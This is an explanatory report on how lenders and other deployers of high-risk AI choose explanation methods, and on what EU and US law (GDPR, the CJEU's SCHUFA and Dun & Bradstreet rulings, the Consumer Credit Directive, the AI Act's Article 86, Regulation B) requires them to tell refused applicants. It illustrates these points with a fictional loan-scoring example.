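# Choosing explanation methods for high-risk AI decisions: risk appetite, regulation and values

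## Who needs an explanation, and what kinds there are

Explainable AI is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. The concern is old. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a substantial explanation component. Interest grew once lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies adopted machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These models are often too complex for anyone to trace from input to output, so engineers have built separate methods to explain them. The methods differ in what they show and how often they mislead, and an organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people has to choose among them.

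Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications and refuses one of them. Four parties may want the refusal explained. The applicant wants to object to the decision or improve their chances next time. The loan officer can overrule the system and wants to know whether to do so in this case. The bank's model validator, who tests models independently of the team that built them, is looking for faults that could affect every other applicant. The regulator wants to check that the bank's lending is legal.

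Researchers and standards bodies have published several lists of these audiences. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, names four roles: the provider, which builds the AI system; the deployer, which uses it to make decisions; the auditor; and the subject, or affected person. Providers mainly want explanations to improve the model, deployers to check its decisions against their own expertise, auditors to check compliance, and subjects to understand how to change the decision. In this scheme the loan officer and the validator both work for the deployer, although the loan officer judges a single case and the validator a whole model. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) has a longer list of roles. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given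 human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so anyone who calls a system explainable has to specify the audience.

The lists differ most over the affected person. Changing a decision can mean recourse, which is taking steps to get a different decision later, or contestation, which is challenging the decision as wrong and seeking its reversal. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says affected people may want an explanation for either purpose, and *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that they may want to learn whether the system discriminates against certain groups. Advice on how to qualify for a loan next year is of little use to someone who thinks the bank should have approved it this year. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) puts consumers' and workers' organisations in the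 same category as affected individuals, along with the staff who handle complaints inside the company.

One document cannot serve all of these people, because an explanation that suits one can be useless to another. For example, a bank might explain that it refused person A because A's profile resembled that of person B, whom it also refused. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, points out that this explanation might help an AI scientist validate the model but does little for the applicant. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recommend comparisons with similar past applicants for the loan officer, who can look at the other files and judge whether the cases are similar enough. For the refused applicant, they recommend a method that identifies which features of the applicant's own profile mattered.

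*Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof of concept that tries to meet the needs of four groups using one dataset on home-equity borrowers. It gives lenders an explanation of every individual prediction. It gives regulators a way to investigate fairness and a stress test of the model's behaviour in extreme scenarios. It gives applicants suggested changes that would make the model class them as creditworthy, and it found such changes for 99% of the people in the test data. It gives data scientists a summary of the data in simple rules, with one rule accounting for 70% of the dataset and two rules for 72%. That summary is helpful to someone building the next model, but it would give an applicant in the remaining 28% a wrong account of their own case.

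A bank that combined all four products in one file would still have to produce and test each separately, and it might not want every reader to see every page. Martens and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. This discloses the bank's proprietary threshold to the applicant, though a regulator may need that figure.

Practice has lagged behind this reasoning. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that explanations of single predictions served mainly engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. Organisations rarely passed the explanations on to the people affected. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues observed in *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, that most explainability requirements for financial institutions still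 do not distinguish between audiences.

### The loan example

An invented scoring rule makes the differences between explanations easier to see. A fictional bank calculates:

Score = 50 + income in thousands − 60 × debt ratio − 10 × missed payments

It deducts a further 15 points if the applicant's debt ratio (debt relative to income) exceeds 0.40 and the applicant has missed any payment. Approval requires a score of at least 50. The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.45 and two missed payments.

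| Step | Calculation | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | 50 |
| Income | + 30 | 80 |
| Debt ratio | − 60 × 0.45 = − 27 | 53 |
| Missed payments | − 10 × 2 = − 20 | 33 |
| High debt combined with a missed payment | − 15 | 18 |

The score is 18, which is 32 points short, so the bank refuses the loan. There is no obvious way to divide the last deduction's 15 points between the debt ratio and the missed payments, because neither would trigger it alone.

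Real credit models can have far more inputs and combine them in far more complicated ways. With a small invented rule, anyone can check an explanation against the true calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation of a complex model is correct or complete.

### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a trained person can follow. The bank's formula is an example, since the table above shows all of it. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. Suppose the loan officer cannot see the formula and can only submit applications and read the scores. A program could resubmit the application with no missed payments, observe a score of 53, and report that the applicant would then have qualified. This post hoc explanation is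 true, but it does not show the officer the formula.

Some writers use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, while others distinguish sharply between them but disagree about which word means what.

A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall. "Your two missed payments lowered your score by 20 points, and by a further 15 because your debt was also high" is local. "Each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 10 points" is part of a global explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a study of European law, argues that the choice between the two depends on whether the legal question concerns a single decision or the entire model. A refused applicant who wants reasons needs at least a local explanation, while a question about a product's safety points towards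 a global one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. This division is only approximate, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treats other people, and a regulator investigating a complaint needs to look at one file.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. The fictional bank's refusal letter would be unfaithful in the same way if it mentioned a short time in the job, since the formula has no such input. Krutský and colleagues treat an explanation that covers only part of a model's behaviour as unfaithful to the rest. A letter that listed the deductions for debt and for missed payments but left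 out the combined penalty would imply a score of 33, when the bank's system calculated 18.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or slightly changes the input. Fresz and colleagues treat these as separate properties, calling the first consistency and the second continuity. Rerunning can change an explanation because some methods rely on random sampling. SHAP, a widely used technique for dividing a model's output among its inputs, is often calculated approximately. Martens and colleagues describe a case in which two runs with different random seeds yield different sets of "important" features for the same applicant, so at most one set can be right to include in a letter to that applicant.

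Sensitivity to small changes in the input is harder to judge. If the fictional applicant's debt ratio were 0.41, the score would be 20.4. At 0.40 the combined penalty disappears and the score is 36. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly between those two ratios because the formula does. An organisation that demanded smooth explanations everywhere would lose some faithfulness, and a validator who sees an explanation change suddenly should check the model before blaming the method.

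### High-risk uses and acceptable risk

A high-risk system is an AI system that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A refused loan can deprive someone of a home, while a badly targeted advertisement does almost no harm, so Martens and colleagues expect much more of explanations in credit scoring and recruitment than in advertising. The European Union's AI Act lists eight high-risk areas in which systems "pose a significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people, as quoted by Krutský and colleagues. These are, roughly, biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, names credit scoring among the listed uses. The duties attached to these uses now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026,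 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Banks also rate how risky their own models are, using different criteria. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list four factors: the materiality of the use, the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, and the potential impact on customers. A model that calculates the bank's capital can be rated high-risk even though it doesn't decide who gets a loan. An opaque model in an important business area is likely to receive a high rating, and is then checked more often and more intensively. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability is therefore most relevant for the models that lack it.

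Deciding how much risk of a bad explanation to accept is partly the job of an organisation's leaders. Their risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk they are willing to accept in pursuit of the organisation's aims. A risk tolerance is a measurable limit that applies this appetite to one activity. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a global retailer. The leaders' stated risk appetite is that disruptions to customer-facing websites must be minimal. The risk tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

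The fictional bank could treat explanations in the same way. Its board might state a low appetite for giving refused applicants false reasons. The tolerance might then be that, in a quarterly sample of 500 refusal letters, no more than five cite a factor that did not lower the applicant's score.

Usage varies here too. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written for large financial institutions, uses the term "risk limits" and avoids "risk tolerance". It also places risk appetite within risk capacity, the most risk an institution can take on before breaching its constraints, including its obligations to customers. A board cannot use a high risk appetite to excuse breaking the law. Where the law forbids misleading reasons outright, the bank can use the figure of five letters in 500 as a trigger for suspending and repairing the system,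 but it still owes those five applicants a correct explanation.

### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Explanation methods describe how a model responds to its inputs, but the question in law and for the people affected is often whether the decision was lawful, correct or changeable. This mismatch is the central problem in choosing a method. Martens and colleagues express part of it as the difference between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about the system's calculation and the second is about the applicant's actual finances, which a model may predict well from proxies without representing what causes people to default.

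Suppose that both missed payments in the example belong to another customer with the same name. The statement that missed payments took 20 points off the applicant's score, and another 15 in combination with high debt, is still faithful to the model. But the refusal is wrong, because the applicant's true score is 53. To find the error, someone has to compare the bank's data with the payment records, which a method that only examines the model's responses cannot do. If only one of the two entries were false, the applicant would have a valid complaint about the data, but the corrected score would be 28 and the bank would still refuse the loan.

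It is similarly hard to judge from an explanation whether the formula is lawful. The formula does not use sex or ethnicity, so a faithful explanation will not mention them. But high debt ratios may be more common in one group than another, and only the pattern of decisions across many applicants would show how much the formula disadvantages that group. Whether that disadvantage is unlawful is a question for lawyers and courts.

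The calculation treats debt, which the applicant can pay down, the same way as missed payments, which they cannot undo. Reducing the debt ratio to 0.40 would raise the score from 18 to 36, still 14 points short. The missed payments would still deduct 20 points. Whether they ever stop counting depends on how long the bank's policy keeps them on file, which the formula does not include.

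## What European law entitles a person to know

An applicant in the European Union who wants the bank to explain its refusal has up to three overlapping rights. The oldest, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers automated decisions of every kind. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives a similar right to people who apply for consumer loans, and the AI Act adds one for people affected by high-risk systems.

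| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) with Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
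| Who must explain | The controller | The creditor | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case; restrictions in legislation | Excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000 | Exceptions in EU or national law; yields where other EU law provides the same right |
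| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

Under the GDPR, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A legal effect is a change in a person's legal position. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the rules cover.

If the fictional bank's computer refuses the loan without human involvement, the GDPR right applies. If a loan officer reads the score of 18, studies the file and reaches an independent view, the decision is not solely automated and the GDPR right may not apply. The credit directive still applies, because the assessment involved automated processing.

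Unlike these two laws, the AI Act applies only if the bank uses AI. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. ECRI (2025), a research institute on consumer credit, finds this definition ambiguous and warns that it could lead to overregulation of well-established statistical models. If the bank's staff had written the scoring formula by hand, it would probably fall outside the AI Act, but the bank would still have to give explanations under the other two laws.

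### The dispute over the GDPR

For years, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

The text of the law supported the narrow reading. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 22(3) gives them at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither article mentions an explanation. That word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about "logic" for information that a controller must give people around the time it obtains their data. At that stage there may be no decision to explain, so the phrase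 could mean a general description of the system.

Supporters of the wider reading argued that the safeguards would be of little use without reasons, because an applicant who does not know why a bank turned them down can hardly contest the decision.

Courts took time to settle the matter. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the aggregate weights that a system uses across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Under this approach, the fictional applicant would learn that each missed payment deducts 10 points, but not that the bank had counted two missed payments. An adviser to the EU's highest court thought that people should receive both the aggregate weights and the reasons for their own result.

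### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

That adviser's opinion concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. If the lender alone had made a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain one, and the lender often could not do so because it did not know SCHUFA's method.

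The court closed this gap on 7 December 2023. The automated calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain this in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

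The ruling also made it harder to avoid the GDPR by adding a human to the process. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe an earlier view that Article 22 did not apply if a person's involvement ensured that the individual case was checked. That view largely ignored automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion. Now, if the score largely determines the result, the agency that produced it has to explain it, even if a lender's employee formally makes the decision. How strongly the lender must rely on the score for this to apply remains a matter of degree.

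### CK and the ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the older dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, found her insufficiently creditworthy.

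CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. The Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

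That decision became final, but the company provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the company had already complied. CK then challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court had to establish exactly what the company owed her, and appointed an expert. The expert thought that the company had to provide at least:

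- the personal data that it had processed to produce each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. In the loan example, the first four items would be the applicant's three inputs, the bank's formula, the points added or deducted at each step and the debt-ratio threshold of 0.40. The list of scores would show whether the bank had applied the same rule to other applicants.

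The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information the company gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused on the basis of profiling that rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The court referred questions to the Court of Justice in 2022, and the case was then on hold until the SCHUFA ruling.

#### What the company had to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives affected people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The Court followed the wider reading of the regulation, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use their right to contest it. A company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

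The word "actually" matters for the choice of method because it comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible account of a different calculation would not meet it. If the real profiling differed from the equal-weighting account CK had received, the company had to explain the difference. The Court did not say how faithful an approximate explanation has to be, or how to measure this.

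The Court did not adopt the expert's list. In paragraph 59 it held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. Under paragraph 61, the affected person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The judgment also cites official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to explain its criteria but does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

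These requirements are easier to meet with a simple model. The fictional bank could describe its whole formula in a few sentences that the applicant could follow, and the judgment gives it no reason to withhold them. A bank whose model combines hundreds of inputs would have to choose what to include and put it in plain language, so it would need some assurance that the shortened explanation was still accurate.

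Paragraph 62 suggests one way of doing this. The Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". This is called a counterfactual explanation. The fictional bank could tell its applicant that it would have approved the loan with no missed payments, or with an income of 62 thousand, which would have brought the score to exactly 50.

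The Court suggested this only tentatively, saying that the national court "could" take this view, among other possibilities, about profiling of the kind at issue. It did not approve every counterfactual statement. If the bank mentioned only the missed payments, the applicant would not learn that income and debt also counted, which may be inconsistent with paragraph 61.

The right to an explanation of the logic is also separate from the right to check the data. In paragraph 63, the Court based the right to verify personal data on another part of Article 15(1), which gives people access to the data itself. An applicant whose file wrongly includes a namesake's missed payments would need the explanation to learn that missed payments mattered, and a copy of the file to find the false entries.

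#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose anything further, claiming a trade secret. The Court rejected this approach but did not require companies to publish their secrets. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's protected data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court (paragraph 74). That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

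Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR does not allow this, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

The expert's list of other people's scores could go through the same procedure. CK might never see it, but a court could use it to check the company's account. This check is weaker than the one the expert proposed because it depends on an authority with the time and skill to examine a scoring model. Górski describes earlier cases in which companies had to disclose the categories of data and the main factors but could withhold source code and exact parameters. The judgment allows similar outcomes, as long as the company does not decide alone what to withhold.

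The fictional bank therefore needs to know how its model works, even if the details are secret. If it buys the model from a vendor that won't reveal the calculation even to the bank, it may be unable to give a court the information the court needs.

#### Exceptions and proposed changes

The GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on one of these exceptions must still explain the decision. Article 23 allows legislation to restrict the right to an explanation, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

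Commentators disagree about which exception a lender can use. ECRI argues that lenders could find it difficult to rely on consent or contractual necessity for credit scoring, and that a legal basis written for the sector would be more stable. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Austria's consumer and mortgage credit laws probably already provide the necessary authorisation.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The same package would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which could matter to an applicant who wants an explanation mainly to support a claim against the bank. Both changes are still proposals. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the consultancy usd, the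 parts of the package outside the AI Act remain in the legislative process, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### The right under the credit directive

Since 20 November 2026, applicants for consumer credit have had a more specific right. It comes from a directive, so they exercise it through the national law that implements it. Wendehorst and Dorffner, for example, discuss the new consumer credit act that Austria was preparing for this purpose.

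Under Article 18(8), the applicant can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The applicant can also give the creditor their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the creditor refuses the application, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that they can have a human assessment.

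Górski considers the directive clearer than the GDPR about when the right arises, because it is enough that the assessment "involves" automated processing. The right applies even if a loan officer made a real decision. The creditor, whom the applicant already knows, must explain the assessment even if an agency supplied the score. A bank that buys scores therefore needs enough information from the agency to explain them.

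It is less clear what the explanation must contain. Górski points out that "logic" could refer to anything from the bare fact that the bank used AI to a full mathematical account of how the model transformed the inputs. He treats the GDPR as an important guide because the two laws use similar language. On that view, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should rule out both extremes, because the first tells the applicant almost nothing and most people could not understand the second. Górski would go further and require a justification of the decision in legal and social terms.

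The directive also gives applicants standards for judging the explanation. A creditor has to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It cannot use special categories of personal data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. An applicant has a ground for complaint if the explanation shows that their online contacts affected the score. The fictional bank uses only financial inputs, so its applicant would do better to check whether those inputs are accurate.

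The most important limits come from the directive's scope. It protects only consumers, so a shopkeeper borrowing for the business cannot rely on it. It does not cover mortgages or, generally, loans above €100,000. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that Austrian mortgage lending falls under a separate statute, which does not specifically mention data from social networks.

### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

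According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the European Parliament added Article 86 to the AI Act in 2023, and neither the Commission's draft nor the national governments' position had an equivalent. They call it the act's only individual right in the strict sense, since the act mostly regulates AI systems as products.

The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. This is deliberately broader than the GDPR's "solely automated" decisions, although the preamble narrows it to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, but they think Article 86 must still add something. They would apply it in principle to any use of a system that can materially influence the result.

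The required content also differs, because the deployer has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose the loan officer considered the score of 18 together with a letter from the applicant's employer. An analysis of the scoring formula could explain the 18 but not how much weight the officer gave to the score or the letter, so the bank would have to record what the officer did.

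The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should apply to Article 86, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful". BEUC wants explanations to identify the specific data used, show how the data led to the outcome, and give people enough information to recognise a possible breach of the AI Act and complain to the authorities. The argument from the shared word is reasonable, but Article 86 lacks the GDPR's phrase "logic involved", so a court could require less detail about the model. BEUC also recommends official guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without waiting for a request, whereas Article 86 itself gives people only a right to obtain an explanation.

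#### The postponed rules

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) days before most of the act was due to apply. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

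Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Digital Omnibus did not postpone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the wording of Article 86 is unchanged and that Article 113 still sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision without a date of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* and a law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the same general starting date for provisions that the omnibus did not postpone.

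However, it applies to decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the provision that makes the listed systems high-risk is Article 6(2), in the postponed Section 1. There are two ways to read this:

- **The right is already effective.** Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so anyone can identify the systems it covers. The legislators postponed specific sections and left Article 86 out. Recital 40, which gives their reasons, refers only to obligations in those sections.
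- **The right has nothing to apply to yet.** No system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, reported a prevailing view that Article 86 depends on the classification rules in Article 6, including its exceptions for systems that do not materially influence decisions.

The second reading fits the act as a whole better, but it means that Article 86's starting date has no effect for sixteen months.

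A transitional rule in the amended Article 111(2) may matter even more. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the AI Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this rule means that a bank that introduced its scoring system in 2025 would owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, unless the system's design had changed significantly. Recital 39 justifies the grace period by the need to give providers time, so an applicant could argue that the grace period should not remove the rights of affected people, but the wording of Article 111(2) makes that argument difficult. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

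The delay also postpones Article 26(11), part of Section 3, which requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner had already identified a gap for people who merely suspect that an organisation used AI. They suggest that where objective signs support the suspicion, including how common such systems are in the sector, the organisation should have to give some account of how it reached its decision.

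A borrower who is refused a loan should therefore rely first on the credit directive or the GDPR. A cautious bank could still answer requests under Article 86 of the AI Act now, since it already has to provide much of the same information.

### Does Article 86 apply to credit at all?

Even once the postponed rules apply, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 is "not applicable in the case of credit scoring", because Article 18(8) of the credit directive already gives applicants an explanation.

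BEUC accepts in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does, although it describes the EU explanation rights as complementary safeguards and wants official guidelines to present them this way. Its main concern is that Article 86 should not reduce the duties under other laws, and those duties would remain under Górski's argument. Wendehorst and Dorffner list credit assessment among the uses that Article 86 covers and choose it as their main example of how people can challenge AI-based decisions, which is hard to reconcile with excluding credit from the article completely.

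The text of Article 86 supports a narrower version of Górski's claim. The article applies "only to the extent that" the right is not available elsewhere, so the rights have to be compared case by case. An ordinary consumer borrower gets nearly everything from the credit directive, so Article 86 would add little. The directive does not cover mortgage applicants or sole traders seeking business loans. If a loan officer makes a real decision on their application without relying heavily on the score, the GDPR's right may not apply either. Article 86 could then be the only one of the three rights they have, and Górski's argument from the consumer directive is no reason to deny it to them.

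The same comparison applies outside lending, though job applicants have no equivalent of the credit directive. When a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading an AI-generated ranking, the GDPR would apply if the ranking largely determined the result. If the ranking only influenced the result, the applicant would need to rely on Article 86.

### Duties towards deployers and authorities

Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which people often cite as explainability requirements, determine what the provider has to prepare for audiences other than the applicant. None of them entitles the applicant to an explanation.

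Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation includes the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. Authorities and assessment bodies can use it to check compliance. Article 78 requires them to protect any trade secrets and source code they obtain, so a regulator may study details of the fictional bank's model that the applicant will never see.

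Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions. These must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not require any particular explanation tool, so a provider could comply with a model simple enough to read directly, or with a complex model and suitable aids to interpretation.

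Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one thing that may help. In the loan example, the officer would need the authority to depart from the result. The officer would also need to know that the score jumps at a debt ratio of 0.40, which a generic list of important factors would not reveal.

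All three articles are among the postponed rules, but the GDPR and the credit directive already require lenders to explain their decisions. A bank that buys a scoring system today therefore has to get the information it needs to do so from the provider by contract.

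## Reasons for refusal and model oversight in the US, Canada and the UK

Outside the European Union, lenders may have to give refused applicants reasons, and they have to satisfy a supervisor that their models are under control. Because the first duty concerns one decision and the second concerns the whole model, a bank can meet one and fail the other. Its validators might understand a model thoroughly while its letters tell applicants only that their score was too low, or its letters might be accurate while the model predicts default badly.

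### What a US refusal notice contains

US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Both cover mortgages and business loans, which the EU's consumer credit directive leaves out, although a business with revenue above $1 million has to make a written request for the reasons. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

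A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. A written refusal contains:

- the action the lender has taken, with its name and address
- a statement that the law forbids discrimination, with the name and address of the responsible federal agency
- either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can request them within 60 days.

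The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B explicitly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The fictional bank therefore could not give "your score was 18 and we require 50" as its only reason.

Regulation B's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is a faithfulness requirement, much like the EU court's insistence on the procedure "actually applied". A lender also cannot leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

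In other respects US law requires less than EU law. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The fictional applicant could learn that late payments and debt were the problem without learning how many late payments the bank had counted, how many points it had deducted for them, or that the rules change at a debt ratio of 0.40. The notice need not include advice on how to qualify next time.

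A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps the applicant check the data. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, such as the two missed payments that belong to a namesake in the earlier example. But if the lender got a rent history directly from a landlord, the applicant has to ask in writing to learn what kind of information the lender used.

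### Turning a score into reason codes

Lenders usually keep a coded list of standard reasons, and a program selects a few for each refusal letter. With a points-based scorecard, which factors hurt the applicant most depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants.

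The fictional bank can try both. Suppose that its records show the averages below.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30 | +32 | 2 | +55 | 25 |
| Debt ratio | −27 | −21 | 6 | −18 | 9 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −6 | 14 | −4 | 16 |
| High debt combined with a missed payment | −15 | −3 | 12 | −3 | 12 |
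| Total score, including the 50 starting points | 18 | 52 | 34 | 80 | 62 |

When the bank compares the applicant with people who just passed, the main problem is missed payments, and income hardly matters. Income becomes the main problem when the comparison is with all applicants. If the bank prints two reasons per letter, its choice of comparison determines whether the letter mentions income. Both letters would describe the formula accurately, and the commentary allows both methods. The first comparison seems more useful to the applicant because it shows what the bank was willing to accept.

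The combined deduction is also hard to report. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons, including "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", but none that combines the two. If the bank assigned the 12-point shortfall to debt, debt would become the main reason under the first comparison, by 18 points to 14. If it assigned the shortfall to missed payments, they would be the main reason, by 26 points to 6. The bank could avoid this arbitrary choice by writing its own reason, "high debt together with a missed payment".

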